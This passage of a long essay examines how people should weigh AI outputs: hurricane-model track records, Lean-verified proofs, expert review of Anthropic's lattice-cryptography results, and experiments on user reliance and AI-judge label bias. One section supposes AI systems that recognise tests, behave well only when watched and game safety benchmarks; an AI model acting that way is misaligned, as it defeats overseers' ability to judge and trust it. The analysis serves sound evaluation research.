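The figures for 2026 are provisional, since the center did not publish its 2025 report until March 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results up to September 6, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. DeepMind's track errors were smaller than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about even on intensity. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported in mid-October that DeepMind's model was still ahead on track forecasts in both oceans.

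Lowry also describes its forecasts of Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October. Three days ahead, it had the landfall right to within a few hours, while the main American and European physics-based systems put it too far west and at least a day late. The center's director told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that the model did less well than the official forecast on the storm's strength. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the Atlantic record for 2026 will contain few strong storms. (NOAA is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the center's parent agency.)

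The forecast with the smallest average error may not be the most useful one. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind had the smallest track errors, but its predicted path jumped back and forth between runs. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 explains that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again every six hours. The center also publishes a measure of consistency, but anyone who looked only at average errors would miss this reason to prefer the official forecast.

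### From testing to use

The center started using DeepMind's model before it had a full season's record. According to Norcross, Google first let outsiders run the model on past storms, and it did well enough for the center to consider its forecasts during the 2025 season. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the center and its partners tested the new AI tools thoroughly before using any for operational decisions, and that forecasters used them more as they gained experience. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, an official at the center says it began using AI models in operations in late June 2025.

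The most important test came that October, when the center predicted that Hurricane Melissa would reach Jamaica as a Category 5. Norcross says that a consistent forecast from Google's model encouraged the center to make that prediction, and Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) credits the model with giving forecasters extra confidence in unusually aggressive forecasts. Forecasters had the tests on past storms and about four months of results, which had not yet been scored against final best tracks. Norcross admits that for most of the season nobody knew how much weight the model deserved. So the center gave the model some deference based on an incomplete record, while also using other models that forecasters knew better.

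Forecasters can't explain why the model works. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes them "a little uncomfortable". They rely on it anyway, much as Goldman's novice could believe someone who keeps predicting eclipses correctly, even without knowing how she does it. But without an explanation, they lack a way to tell in advance which storms the model will get wrong. A record of average errors can't show whether the model will fail on a storm unlike any in the record.

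### Letting past errors set the weights

Forecasters usually combine several models rather than follow one, and the center has automated two ways of doing this. A simple consensus averages its members' forecasts equally, while the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA) weights them unequally. The center developed HCCA in 2015 and sets its weights from a set of training forecasts (Penny, Simon and colleagues, 2018, *A Description of the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP) Corrected Consensus Approach*). According to Cangialosi and colleagues, HCCA also tries to correct each member's biases, such as placing storms too far east. How much HCCA defers to each model therefore depends on that model's past errors, regardless of who developed it.

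A simplified example, which is not HCCA's actual formula, shows what the weights can achieve. Two models predict how far east a storm will be. Model A's typical (root-mean-square) error is 60 miles and model B's is 120. Neither leans to one side, and their errors are independent. The best weights are then inversely proportional to the squares of the errors:

A : B = 1/60² : 1/120² = 4 : 1.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined forecast has a typical error of

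√(0.8² × 60² + 0.2² × 120²) ≈ 54 miles,

which is better than A alone. An equal average would have an error of about 67 miles, which is worse than A alone. So a forecaster who knows the models' records can gain something even from the poor one, whereas a forecaster who doesn't know them may do worse by consulting it. If the two models tended to make the same mistakes, she would gain less from combining them.

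The evidence that this works for hurricanes is good for 2025 and mixed over a longer period. In the Atlantic that year, HCCA had smaller track errors than the simple consensus at every lead time, including 87.4 nautical miles against 98.8 at three days. At five days, its error was also smaller than that of DeepMind's model, at 162.4 nautical miles against 173.1. But over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, the simple consensus was slightly more accurate at the longer lead times. Weights fitted to past forecasts can become less accurate when the models or the storms change.

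The center has been slow to give DeepMind's model a weight of its own. In April 2026, *New Publication* (2026), from CIRA, a research institute that works with the center, said that the model's performance had prompted work to include it in both kinds of consensus. The center's June 1 list of models includes it in the simple averages but not among HCCA's inputs. It is one of six members of the Atlantic track consensus, so when all six are available, it counts for a sixth, the same as the others, even though it has the best recent record. Presumably the center wanted more forecasts before fitting a weight to it.

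There are good reasons for this caution. Hogsett says that it takes a long time to evaluate a new model fully, and that the center doesn't like to judge a model's overall value by one success or failure. One good season isn't enough either. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Tropical Cyclone Forecast Verification*, a page last updated in 2012, finds that the best model changed almost every year from 1994 to 2009. According to the page, forecasters couldn't tell in advance which model would be best, but their official forecast was usually about as good as that year's best model because they combined models. According to more recent NOAA slides, the best model often varies from season to season, partly because developers change their models. DeepMind's model has kept its lead in track forecasts through most of a second season, which is better evidence than a single season, though Google revised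 the model during the first.

The center also uses its record to show the public how much to trust its forecasts. The cone on hurricane maps is made from circles along the predicted track, each large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the past five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles for a one-day forecast and 200 for a five-day forecast. A family just outside the cone can therefore tell that storms have ended up outside the circles about a third of the time. Few users of AI systems get a comparable record of past errors with an answer.

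### What other fields would need

Hurricane forecasting is unusually well suited to verified track records. The outcome of every forecast is known within five days. The National Hurricane Center made 538 official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025, so cases accumulate quickly, if unevenly. The center has every forecast on file before the outcome is known, and its rules determine which ones count. Someone other than the developer scores the forecasts.

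That last condition holds less firmly than it might appear to. Google DeepMind lists Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin and Hogsett as co-authors on its August 2026 paper on the model in *Nature*, so several of the people who have scored or assessed the model for the public also helped with research on it. The center also worked with Google to develop the model. But the scoring rules are older than the model, and the center applies them to its own forecasts too. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the center missed its own accuracy targets for both track and intensity in the 2025 season. They also report that the main American weather model, which comes from the center's parent agency, had a five-day track error of 362.3 nautical miles in the Atlantic, more than twice DeepMind's and not far below the no-skill baseline's 428.8.

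Hurricane forecasting has two further advantages. The center learns the outcomes with almost no extra work, because it has to track each storm anyway to make the next forecast. The outcome is also a fair test of the prediction, because a forecast may lead people to board up their windows and leave, but it doesn't alter the storm.

Medicine has plenty of cases but often lacks the outcomes. To find the patients whom IDx-DR wrongly cleared, a clinic would need the specialist examinations that the program was meant to make unnecessary. Some medical predictions do resolve quickly, such as a warning that a hospital patient will deteriorate overnight. But if staff respond with treatment and the patient recovers, it is hard to tell whether the treatment worked or she was never in danger. In medicine, the developer also often scores the system's predictions. Hospitals could at least borrow the idea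 of a baseline by checking how well a crude rule based on age and years with diabetes would have done on the same patients.

In law, outcomes come more slowly and are less representative. Most contract clauses never come before a judge, and those that do are unlikely to be typical, because parties have less reason to fight over a clause whose meaning is plain. Confidentiality would also make it hard for an outsider to collect the cases. Some legal work is closer to forecasting. Anyone with a law library can check whether a cited judgment exists, and a prediction of how a court will rule can be checked once the court has ruled. A verified record is feasible for those tasks, but a client could infer little from it about whether the same system drafts contracts that hold up in court.

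Advice about research is even harder to verify. When an AI system recommends one line of research over another, the results may take years, and usually nobody pursues the rejected line to see whether it would have done better. There is also no agreed way to measure error, since a failed experiment may still have been worth running. A laboratory could have the system predict the result of each experiment beforehand, record the predictions, and have someone else score them, which would be close to what the hurricane center does. But good predictions would be limited evidence that the system can choose which experiments are worth doing, just as Levy's well-fitted brake pads were poor evidence that the car had needed them.

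## The case for checking the work instead of the source

A developer's reputation and a verified track record are both evidence about the source of an answer. The third position is that people who can inspect the answer itself, or the reasons for it, should do that first. When a laboratory is choosing between two experiments that an AI system has proposed, its scientists can read the reasons for each and look for mistakes instead of relying on the system's past predictions. In the same way, the customer of Levy's mechanic could ask to see the old brake pads.

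### Whether to set one's own reasons aside

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for nearly the opposite when the source is an authority. Under her preemption thesis, as Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) describes it, a person who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief and let it replace all her own reasons on the question. Lange considers the same rule for AI systems. The main argument for it is that if a system is right more often than its user, any compromise between its answers and hers will make her less accurate than adopting its answers would.

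Suppose a program is right in 95% of cases and its user, judging alone, in 70%. If each case has only two possible answers and the program's errors are independent of the user's, they will disagree in 32% of cases, and the program will be right in 89% of those. If the user follows her own judgement in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy will be just under 89%, compared with 95% if she always follows the program.

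She can beat the program only if she can pick out the cases it gets wrong. If a given result is right 95% of the time, the odds in its favour are 19 to 1. To overturn it, she needs evidence that the program hasn't used and that is more than 19 times as likely if the result is wrong as if it is right. A hunch won't be enough, but a patient's sudden loss of vision might be if the program saw only photographs.

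Lange's first objection to preemption is that an authority can miss reasons that a non-expert has. He thinks this problem is worse with AI, because users may assume that a system with a very good record has already taken their reasons into account. The objection holds even for a user who knows far less than the system. A patient, for example, knows her own symptoms.

His other objections have less force for such a user. He argues that preemption can trap people into trusting a bad authority, and that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that might reveal one. The danger is real, but a novice with few reasons of her own won't escape it by weighing them too. An outside count of the system's errors would help her more. Lange also objects that a user who gives up her own reasons for an unexplained output is left with no reasons at all. A novice has little to lose this way, but a doctor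 could lose a good deal, including the skill to notice when the system fails.

Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output is one reason to weigh along with the rest. He thinks users should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. Otherwise, they should defer. Only the last of these grounds is about the particular case. To apply the others, a user needs to know how reliable the system is and at which tasks, which a track record would show. For a novice with no special evidence, then, preemption and total evidence lead to the same action. Lackey's *To preempt or not to preempt* (2016) rejects both as general policies, arguing that we should neither always add an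 authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking a proof can replace most deference to its source. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Software called a proof assistant does the checking. Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, accepts or rejects a proof by the same rules whether the author is a famous laboratory, an unknown student or an AI system with a record of lying.

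Until recently, few people had the time to check a result by writing a formal proof. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

A person still has to read the statement that those 13 million lines prove, even though nobody has to read the lines themselves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how a statement can be mistranslated into Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless translation lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the translated statement is false.

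Lean would at least reject any proof of that statement. A true statement that differs from the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a problem whose answer is 129. The AI's formal version stated only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. Of 314 statements that the system had proved, about 74% were true and non-trivial, but only an estimated 43% captured the original problem. The 43% figure is rough because it comes from one person's audit of 45 examples.

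Specialists make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers by hand and reviewed each translation in depth. They then had AI models audit the results, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. The models' reputation mattered little here because people could check each fault they reported, but it matters more when a model reports no faults. *M2F* (2026), on translating textbooks into Lean, lets AI reviewers help sort statements but leaves the final decision to human auditors, because the AI reviewers may miss the same errors as the models that wrote the statements.

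People can end up deferring to the label "checked in Lean." In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to Xena, in around 38 of the 290 papers with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper.

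Even when Lean has confirmed the main theorem, the written argument may differ from the one Lean checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the written version requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean estimate requires five and is therefore weaker. The theorem still holds, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written estimate has to check it herself. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) add that a certified answer can leave mathematicians without the understanding they want from a proof. Wanting that understanding is a good reason to ask for more than a certificate, but it doesn't give mathematicians grounds to doubt the answer.

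Still, people may need to check only a tiny part of the whole. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. A reader who trusts Lean has to check only those 26,000 lines, which are 0.4% of the length of the proof. People had even less to check for Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a comparison program confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Lean's standard library, which human experts maintain.

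The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is also basically an appeal to authority. He has a point, since Lean has had a bug in the part that is supposed to rule out false proofs. Xena describes an attempt to check the Fermat proof that ran out of memory and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores. People without such a machine have to take someone's word that the check succeeded, but anyone with the hardware can repeat it without having to judge Anthropic's honesty about the mathematics.

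### Cryptographers judge an AI's results

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, so checking the work means having experts read it. In late November 2026, people online speculated that AI had broken important encryption. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break. Outsiders could only decide how much to believe the rumours.

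The next day, Anthropic published results that one of its models had found about lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. A panel of 21 named cryptographers, serving in a personal capacity, released the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Several panel members had already had the results for two weeks.

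Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm for attacking certain lattices that have extra algebraic structure. For a lattice built from a fixed number of components, each of size n, it takes about n^(O(log n)) steps, which grows far more slowly than an exponential. The advantage appears only as n becomes very large. Two US encryption standards use structured lattices, but they keep n at 256 and add security by adding components. The panel found that at the standards' smallest settings, the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical. The panel expected the attack to improve and recommended continuing the move to the new standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, also found no practical attack.

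These conclusions depend on the algorithm and the sizes of the lattices, so they would be the same if an unknown student had submitted the papers. Cryptographers had treated human claims the same way. In 2024, Yilei Chen claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems, then withdrew the claim after readers found a bug (Aaronson, *That IACR preprint*, 2024). In August 2026, three researchers showed that another such algorithm, by Daniel Simon, could not work no matter how he repaired the analysis (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026).

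The panel could not judge every claim on its merits. Anthropic also said it had found no better attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Unlike an algorithm, a failed search leaves little to examine, and its value as evidence depends on how hard the firm looked. The panel therefore urged AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had spent on each. The panel also used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need.

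Sometimes there are good reasons to keep the work secret. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods. Publication could help attackers, but without it most outsiders again have to rely on the firms' reputations. They can also consider that both firms say they are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027 instead of over several years. Moving that quickly would be expensive, which suggests that the firms believe their own claim.

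### Evidence before audits

The panel could assess Anthropic's algorithm because it was a precise claim. Claims that an AI system is safe are rarely so precise. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that much of the talk about auditing AI companies is therefore premature. She is concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and that companies' statements on the subject are too general to verify or disprove. An auditor who certified them would be replacing the company's judgement with her own, and the public would have to defer to her.

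Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but could judge for themselves whether the evidence supported the conclusions. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could join the argument. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, and an investigator who was too friendly to a company would be easier to spot. Cotra admits that full openness isn't possible. METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation, for example, but not its prompts or code.

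Her argument also applies to verified track records. People can't count how often a system has been right until they agree on what counts as right. Meteorologists agree on where a hurricane went, but people don't agree on what would count as a system being under control, so an auditor would have nothing definite to count.

### Systems that can recognise a test

A long record of good behaviour is weak evidence about a system that can tell when someone is testing it. DeepMind's hurricane model gets the same weather data whether or not anyone will score the forecast, but a language model acting as an agent may be able to tell from its instructions and surroundings that a task is artificial.

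Suppose an unsafe system recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. It will pass as often as a safe system would. The ratio in Goldman's formula is then 1, so even a thousand passes don't change the odds that the system is safe. Now suppose it recognises only 90% of tests and misbehaves in half of the others. It will fail 5% of all tests, so a hundred independent tests will have a more than 99% chance of catching it. Making some tests indistinguishable from real work can therefore be more useful than running thousands of tests that the system can recognise.

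It is unclear how often current systems behave this way. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has only taught models to game the benchmarks meant to measure whether they act as their developers intend. Asking the model is unreliable, as Anthropic conceded when it withdrew its claims about what Claude had believed during the July incidents.

A record from real use avoids part of this problem, because its cases aren't tests. But it covers only situations that have already come up. A purchasing agent that has placed 10,000 small orders correctly has never had the chance to empty the company's account, so its record can't show whether it would. The record also can't show whether a well-behaved agent would make worse decisions about large sums. Even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change, a clean record can miss rare failures.

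An advantage of checking the work is that it doesn't require knowing whether the system is trustworthy. A valid proof is still valid if it comes from a deceptive system, and a bank that requires a person to approve every large payment doesn't have to predict what its AI agent would do without approval.

### When checking costs too much

Most users, like the doctor with a negative result from IDx-DR, can't inspect most outputs. A client who can't judge a contract clause can hire a lawyer to check it, but checking it may take the lawyer as long as writing it would have. The client then has to decide which lawyer to believe, which is Goldman's problem again. Nearly everyone who read that the lattice attack was impractical believed the panel because of its members' credentials.

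Checking can become easier. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) argued from case studies that it is often practical for authors to include computer-checked proofs with their theorems, and AI has since greatly reduced the effort such proofs take. But easier proofs don't help verify an eye diagnosis, whose truth depends on the condition of the patient's eye.

When a check is possible but expensive, the user needs a rough idea of the system's error rate to decide whether the check is worth paying for. Suppose a lawyer who would catch any mistake charges $300 to check a clause, and a missed mistake would cost the client $10,000. The check is worth paying for only if the system gets more than 3% of such clauses wrong. The client can't learn that rate from a single clause, but a company with thousands of contracts could have lawyers check a random sample in full and use its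 error rate to decide how much to rely on the system for the rest.

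## Whether users, AI judges and regulators go by the name

Few users of AI have a measured error rate to go by, but they still have to decide how much of its output to accept. The arguments so far have been about what should guide that decision. Experiments and surveys can show what actually guides it, both for users and for the AI models that now grade other models' work. Regulators make a related choice when they decide which developers to supervise, and the laws show which criteria they use.

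### The same feedback under two descriptions

The most direct test of whether a name matters is to change it while keeping the system the same. *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this, with 42 students from computer science courses at a large US university. Each student did a practice job interview over video. Trained human raters then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and anxiety, and used the scores to pick advice from a prepared list. A few days later, the researchers showed the students their scores and advice and told them that an AI system had produced both.

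Half the students read that a graduate student had built the system, using a decision tree (a simple kind of model) and 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta AI had built it, using a neural network trained on 63 million news articles and then on over 100 interview transcripts. The description also called the model "Basic" or "Advanced". Every student had to pass a short quiz about the description before continuing.

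The students rated six of their own answers before reading the description, then again with the system's scores in view. Those who had read about Meta's model moved further towards the system's scores. They also agreed more with its advice and said they were more willing to apply it in future interviews. But their answers to 12 questions about trust did not differ significantly from the other group's. This is the gap between trust and reliance that Everett and colleagues describe, although with 21 students in each group the study could easily have missed a modest difference in trust. The study compared the groups on six measures, and only two differences would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests. Those two measured how students used the system's scores rather than what they said about the system, namely how closely their ratings matched the scores and how far they moved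 towards them.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of Meta's name, because the developer, the method, the amount of data and the "Advanced" label all changed together. The students also had some reason to respond as they did, since a large neural network probably would judge interviews better than a decision tree. But the two systems had similar amounts of data from actual interviews, and the graduate student's may have had slightly more. The students who moved further were therefore responding to something other than how much interview data the system had, and the feedback they moved towards was no better.

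### Trust with and without use

Outside the laboratory, people often know a developer's name long before they use its products. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants and asked them to rank providers by trustworthiness. Zou works for Profound, which helps brands track how AI assistants present them and so has a commercial interest in this market. She discusses trust mainly as confidence that a provider will handle personal information responsibly, so the rankings are weak evidence of whether people think a model's answers are right.

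Among people who knew of Gemini but didn't use it, 60% put it among their three most trusted assistants. The figure was 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude. Among people who did use Claude, however, 76% put it in their top three. Zou concludes that people trust ChatGPT and Gemini because OpenAI and Google are famous, but come to trust Claude by using it.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible, since many people evidently trust these products without using them. The second half is less convincing, because ChatGPT's figure is also 24 points higher among its users, at about 78%, slightly above Claude's. The two products therefore score about equally among their own users, and Claude's gap is larger because it starts from a lower figure.

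The non-users of Claude and ChatGPT are also very different groups. About 45% of the sample had heard of Claude but hadn't used it in the past month, compared with about 13% for ChatGPT. People who avoid the most popular assistant may do so because they distrust it. More generally, people may use a product because they already trust it, and Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't distinguish this from trust that grows with use.

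Still, users don't rank providers by size alone. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of respondents and Claude for 7%, but 59% of the 592 people who ranked both put Claude higher. Some of them may have learned something from experience that they couldn't have learned from the name alone. But experience can teach people how accurate a system is only if they find out when it is wrong.

### Whether users learn from a system's errors

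*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. In the third, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. An AI assistant then advised them on five of the questions, one per round, either in a conversation or with a one-line hint. In the first four rounds, it argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Some students saw the correct answer after each round and others never did. In the fifth round, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, on the question the student had most confidently answered correctly.

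Among students who talked with the assistant and saw the correct answers, 67% gave up their right answer if the assistant had previously been accurate, compared with 21% if it had been inaccurate. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. So the students took account of the assistant's record when they could see it, but without feedback, four rounds of conversation with an assistant that was always wrong left them no more cautious.

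It is easy to misread the 67% as the share of people who followed good advice. All of these figures measure how often bad advice succeeded, and a good record made it succeed more often. But the students who followed it were behaving sensibly. The feedback had just shown each of them that two of their four earlier answers, all of them confident, were wrong, while the assistant had been right four times out of four. Suppose a student began with no idea how accurate the assistant was. A standard rule, due to Laplace, estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n trials as

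(s + 1) / (n + 2) = (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) ≈ 83%.

If the student thought her own confident answers were right half the time, the odds favoured the assistant by five to one. She lost the bet because the assistant changed its behaviour in the fifth round, which she couldn't have predicted from the first four.

Students also made the opposite mistake. In the first experiment, after watching the assistant get four answers out of four wrong, 61% of students still adopted its answer to the fifth and last question, which they were unsure about. About 40% would have done so by guessing. These students knew that the assistant was often wrong, since they rated it much less accurate than other students rated an accurate one. But they could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them, as it was. A user who only counts errors cannot tell either, and the difference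 matters if she is deciding whether to trust the system with something new.

Without feedback, students in the second experiment followed the assistant about 90% of the time, whether it had been right in all, half or none of the earlier rounds. They rated the accurate assistant as wrong less often, so they had learned something from the conversations, but it didn't affect what they did in the last round.

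Students responded to the assistant's arguments as well as to its record. In the third experiment, when students had seen the assistant get everything right, a one-line hint changed 25% of their answers and a conversation changed 67%. This partly supports the worry about Goldman's first kind of evidence, that a novice may mistake skill in argument for expertise. But the arguments did carry some information. In the early rounds without feedback, the assistant persuaded students 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong, while one-line hints showed no such advantage when right.

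Reliance tended to start high and fall when people learned of errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to trust an assistant more as it proved itself. The fourth experiment compared an AI model, GPT-5, with human advisers, and used paid participants recruited online instead of students. In the first disagreement, before any adviser had a track record, participants switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50%. In the last round, 90% of participants switched to the AI's answer if it had always been right for them, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

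The participants in that experiment knew only that they were talking to "an advisor", though 94% of those talking to an AI guessed correctly that it was one. No developer's name appeared, so the name can't directly explain the high starting point. People may judge any AI model by a general opinion they formed by using well-known ones. The AI may also have argued better, since its messages were about four times as long.

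The puzzles in these experiments had definite answers, and the feedback came within minutes. Few real uses of AI are like this. A doctor using IDx-DR, for example, is more like the students who never saw the correct answers. If the results apply to her, using the program will do little to correct her initial opinion of it.

### Telling users the record

Users who can't observe a system's errors might still be able to read a count of them. Jones and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Ming Yin and others, in which people relied more on systems the experimenters described as more accurate. Yin's team also found that the effect of the stated accuracy depended on how accurate the system then appeared.

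A stated record may be far from enough, however. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants did a difficult task alone and got 37.0% of cases right. They then saw an AI system's answers, along with the information that it had historically been right about 76% of the time, and their accuracy rose to 49.8%. If the system performed as well as it had before, they could have scored about 76% by copying its answers. They therefore captured about a third of the available gain:

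(49.8 − 37.0) / (76 − 37.0) ≈ 0.33.

When participants then read explanations of the system's answers, they grew more confident but no more accurate. The sample was small (the reported statistics imply 27 people), and it is unclear whether participants doubted the 76% figure or overrated themselves. Either way, the argument for preemption predicts this loss. People who were right about a third of the time kept overruling a system that was right about three-quarters of the time, and they evidently couldn't tell when it was wrong.

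Many users won't know what to do with a percentage, so some researchers have tested a simpler signal, the certification label. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports three studies in which a label on an AI system increased people's trust in it and their intention to use it. Interviews and survey results in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) suggest that labels appeal more when the stakes are high. Labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about how well the system performs were harder to address.

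That second finding weakens the case for using a label in place of a track record, because a track record is about performance. In Goldman's terms, a label turns a track record back into a credential, and a careless auditor's label may work as well as a careful one's.

None of these experiments set a developer's name against an audited error rate, which would be the most direct test of which one users go by. Such an experiment could show users a famous firm's model with a poor record next to an unknown firm's model with a good one. The existing results suggest that users respond to both kinds of information when they get them, but in practice they usually get the name rather than the error rate.

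### Swapping the names on a text

AI judges grade the answers in many benchmarks and could also score the cases in a track record. If a judge gives a text higher marks because of the name on it, those scores partly measure the reputation they are supposed to test.

Researchers can test whether a judge goes by the name by showing it the same text under different names. Any consistent change in the score must then come from the name. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the true names, and with the names swapped in two different ways. The table shows how often Claude chose posts it had written as the best.

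| Name shown on Claude's posts | Share of Claude's votes |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Claude | 60.0% |
| ChatGPT | 54.2% |
| Gemini | 18.5% |

All four rows use the same posts. The rivals' names changed too, so the last row combines any penalty for the name "Gemini" with any bonus for the ChatGPT posts that now carried Claude's name. But the other judges show much the same pattern. Gemini preferred its own posts 45.3% of the time with names hidden, but only 11.3% of the time with the true names showing. When the judges rated separate qualities such as coherence instead of picking a winner, the shifts were at most 12 percentage points.

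These effects are large, but the study was small. It used ten titles and three models that their developers have since replaced, and Saraf and colleagues report no significance tests. The evidence is too limited to conclude that AI judges in general favor Claude's name and penalize Gemini's.

The study also leaves it unclear how much of the effect comes from reputation, because one of the names each judge sees is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of ownership separately. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then judged one another's choices on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no text, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. Without labels, the judges showed no preference for their own choices once the researchers allowed for the quality of the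 choices and for two judges that barely varied their scores.

The researchers then presented choices as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", without naming any model. The judges scored the same choices 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as their own, and the effect was about as large when the label was false. Most judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. In a second test, with research proposals, the effect was smaller, at about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The judges rated proposals labelled as their own higher overall but slightly less feasible, so general leniency alone does not explain the result.

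Ownership could therefore explain why Claude voted more for its own posts when its name appeared, but not why Gemini voted less for its own or why ChatGPT voted more for Claude's. The Gemini and ChatGPT results look more like an effect of reputation, which the models presumably learned from text about one another.

Hiding the names may do little to reduce AI judges' bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges compared medical answers from several models. With names hidden, the judges favoured their own answers by an average of 1.24 places in the ranking. When the researchers revealed the names, the bias shrank by only 0.09 places. The judges were probably responding to features of the text, such as its style or format. Chae and colleagues' task had removed those features, which may be why they found no bias without labels. Anyone who uses an AI judge to score a track record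 should therefore hide the names and also avoid having a model judge its own answers.

### When a prestigious source disagrees

AI systems also have to decide how much to accept from other AI systems, for example when one model drafts a medical recommendation and another objects. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) asked five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving any reasons. They left the other assistant anonymous in one condition and described it as "specialized in the domain" in another.

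GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the anonymous assistant disagreed and 16.9% when the specialist did. Four of the five models changed their answers more often overall with the specialist label, by 2.6 to 6.9 percentage points. The fifth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, changed its answers slightly less often.

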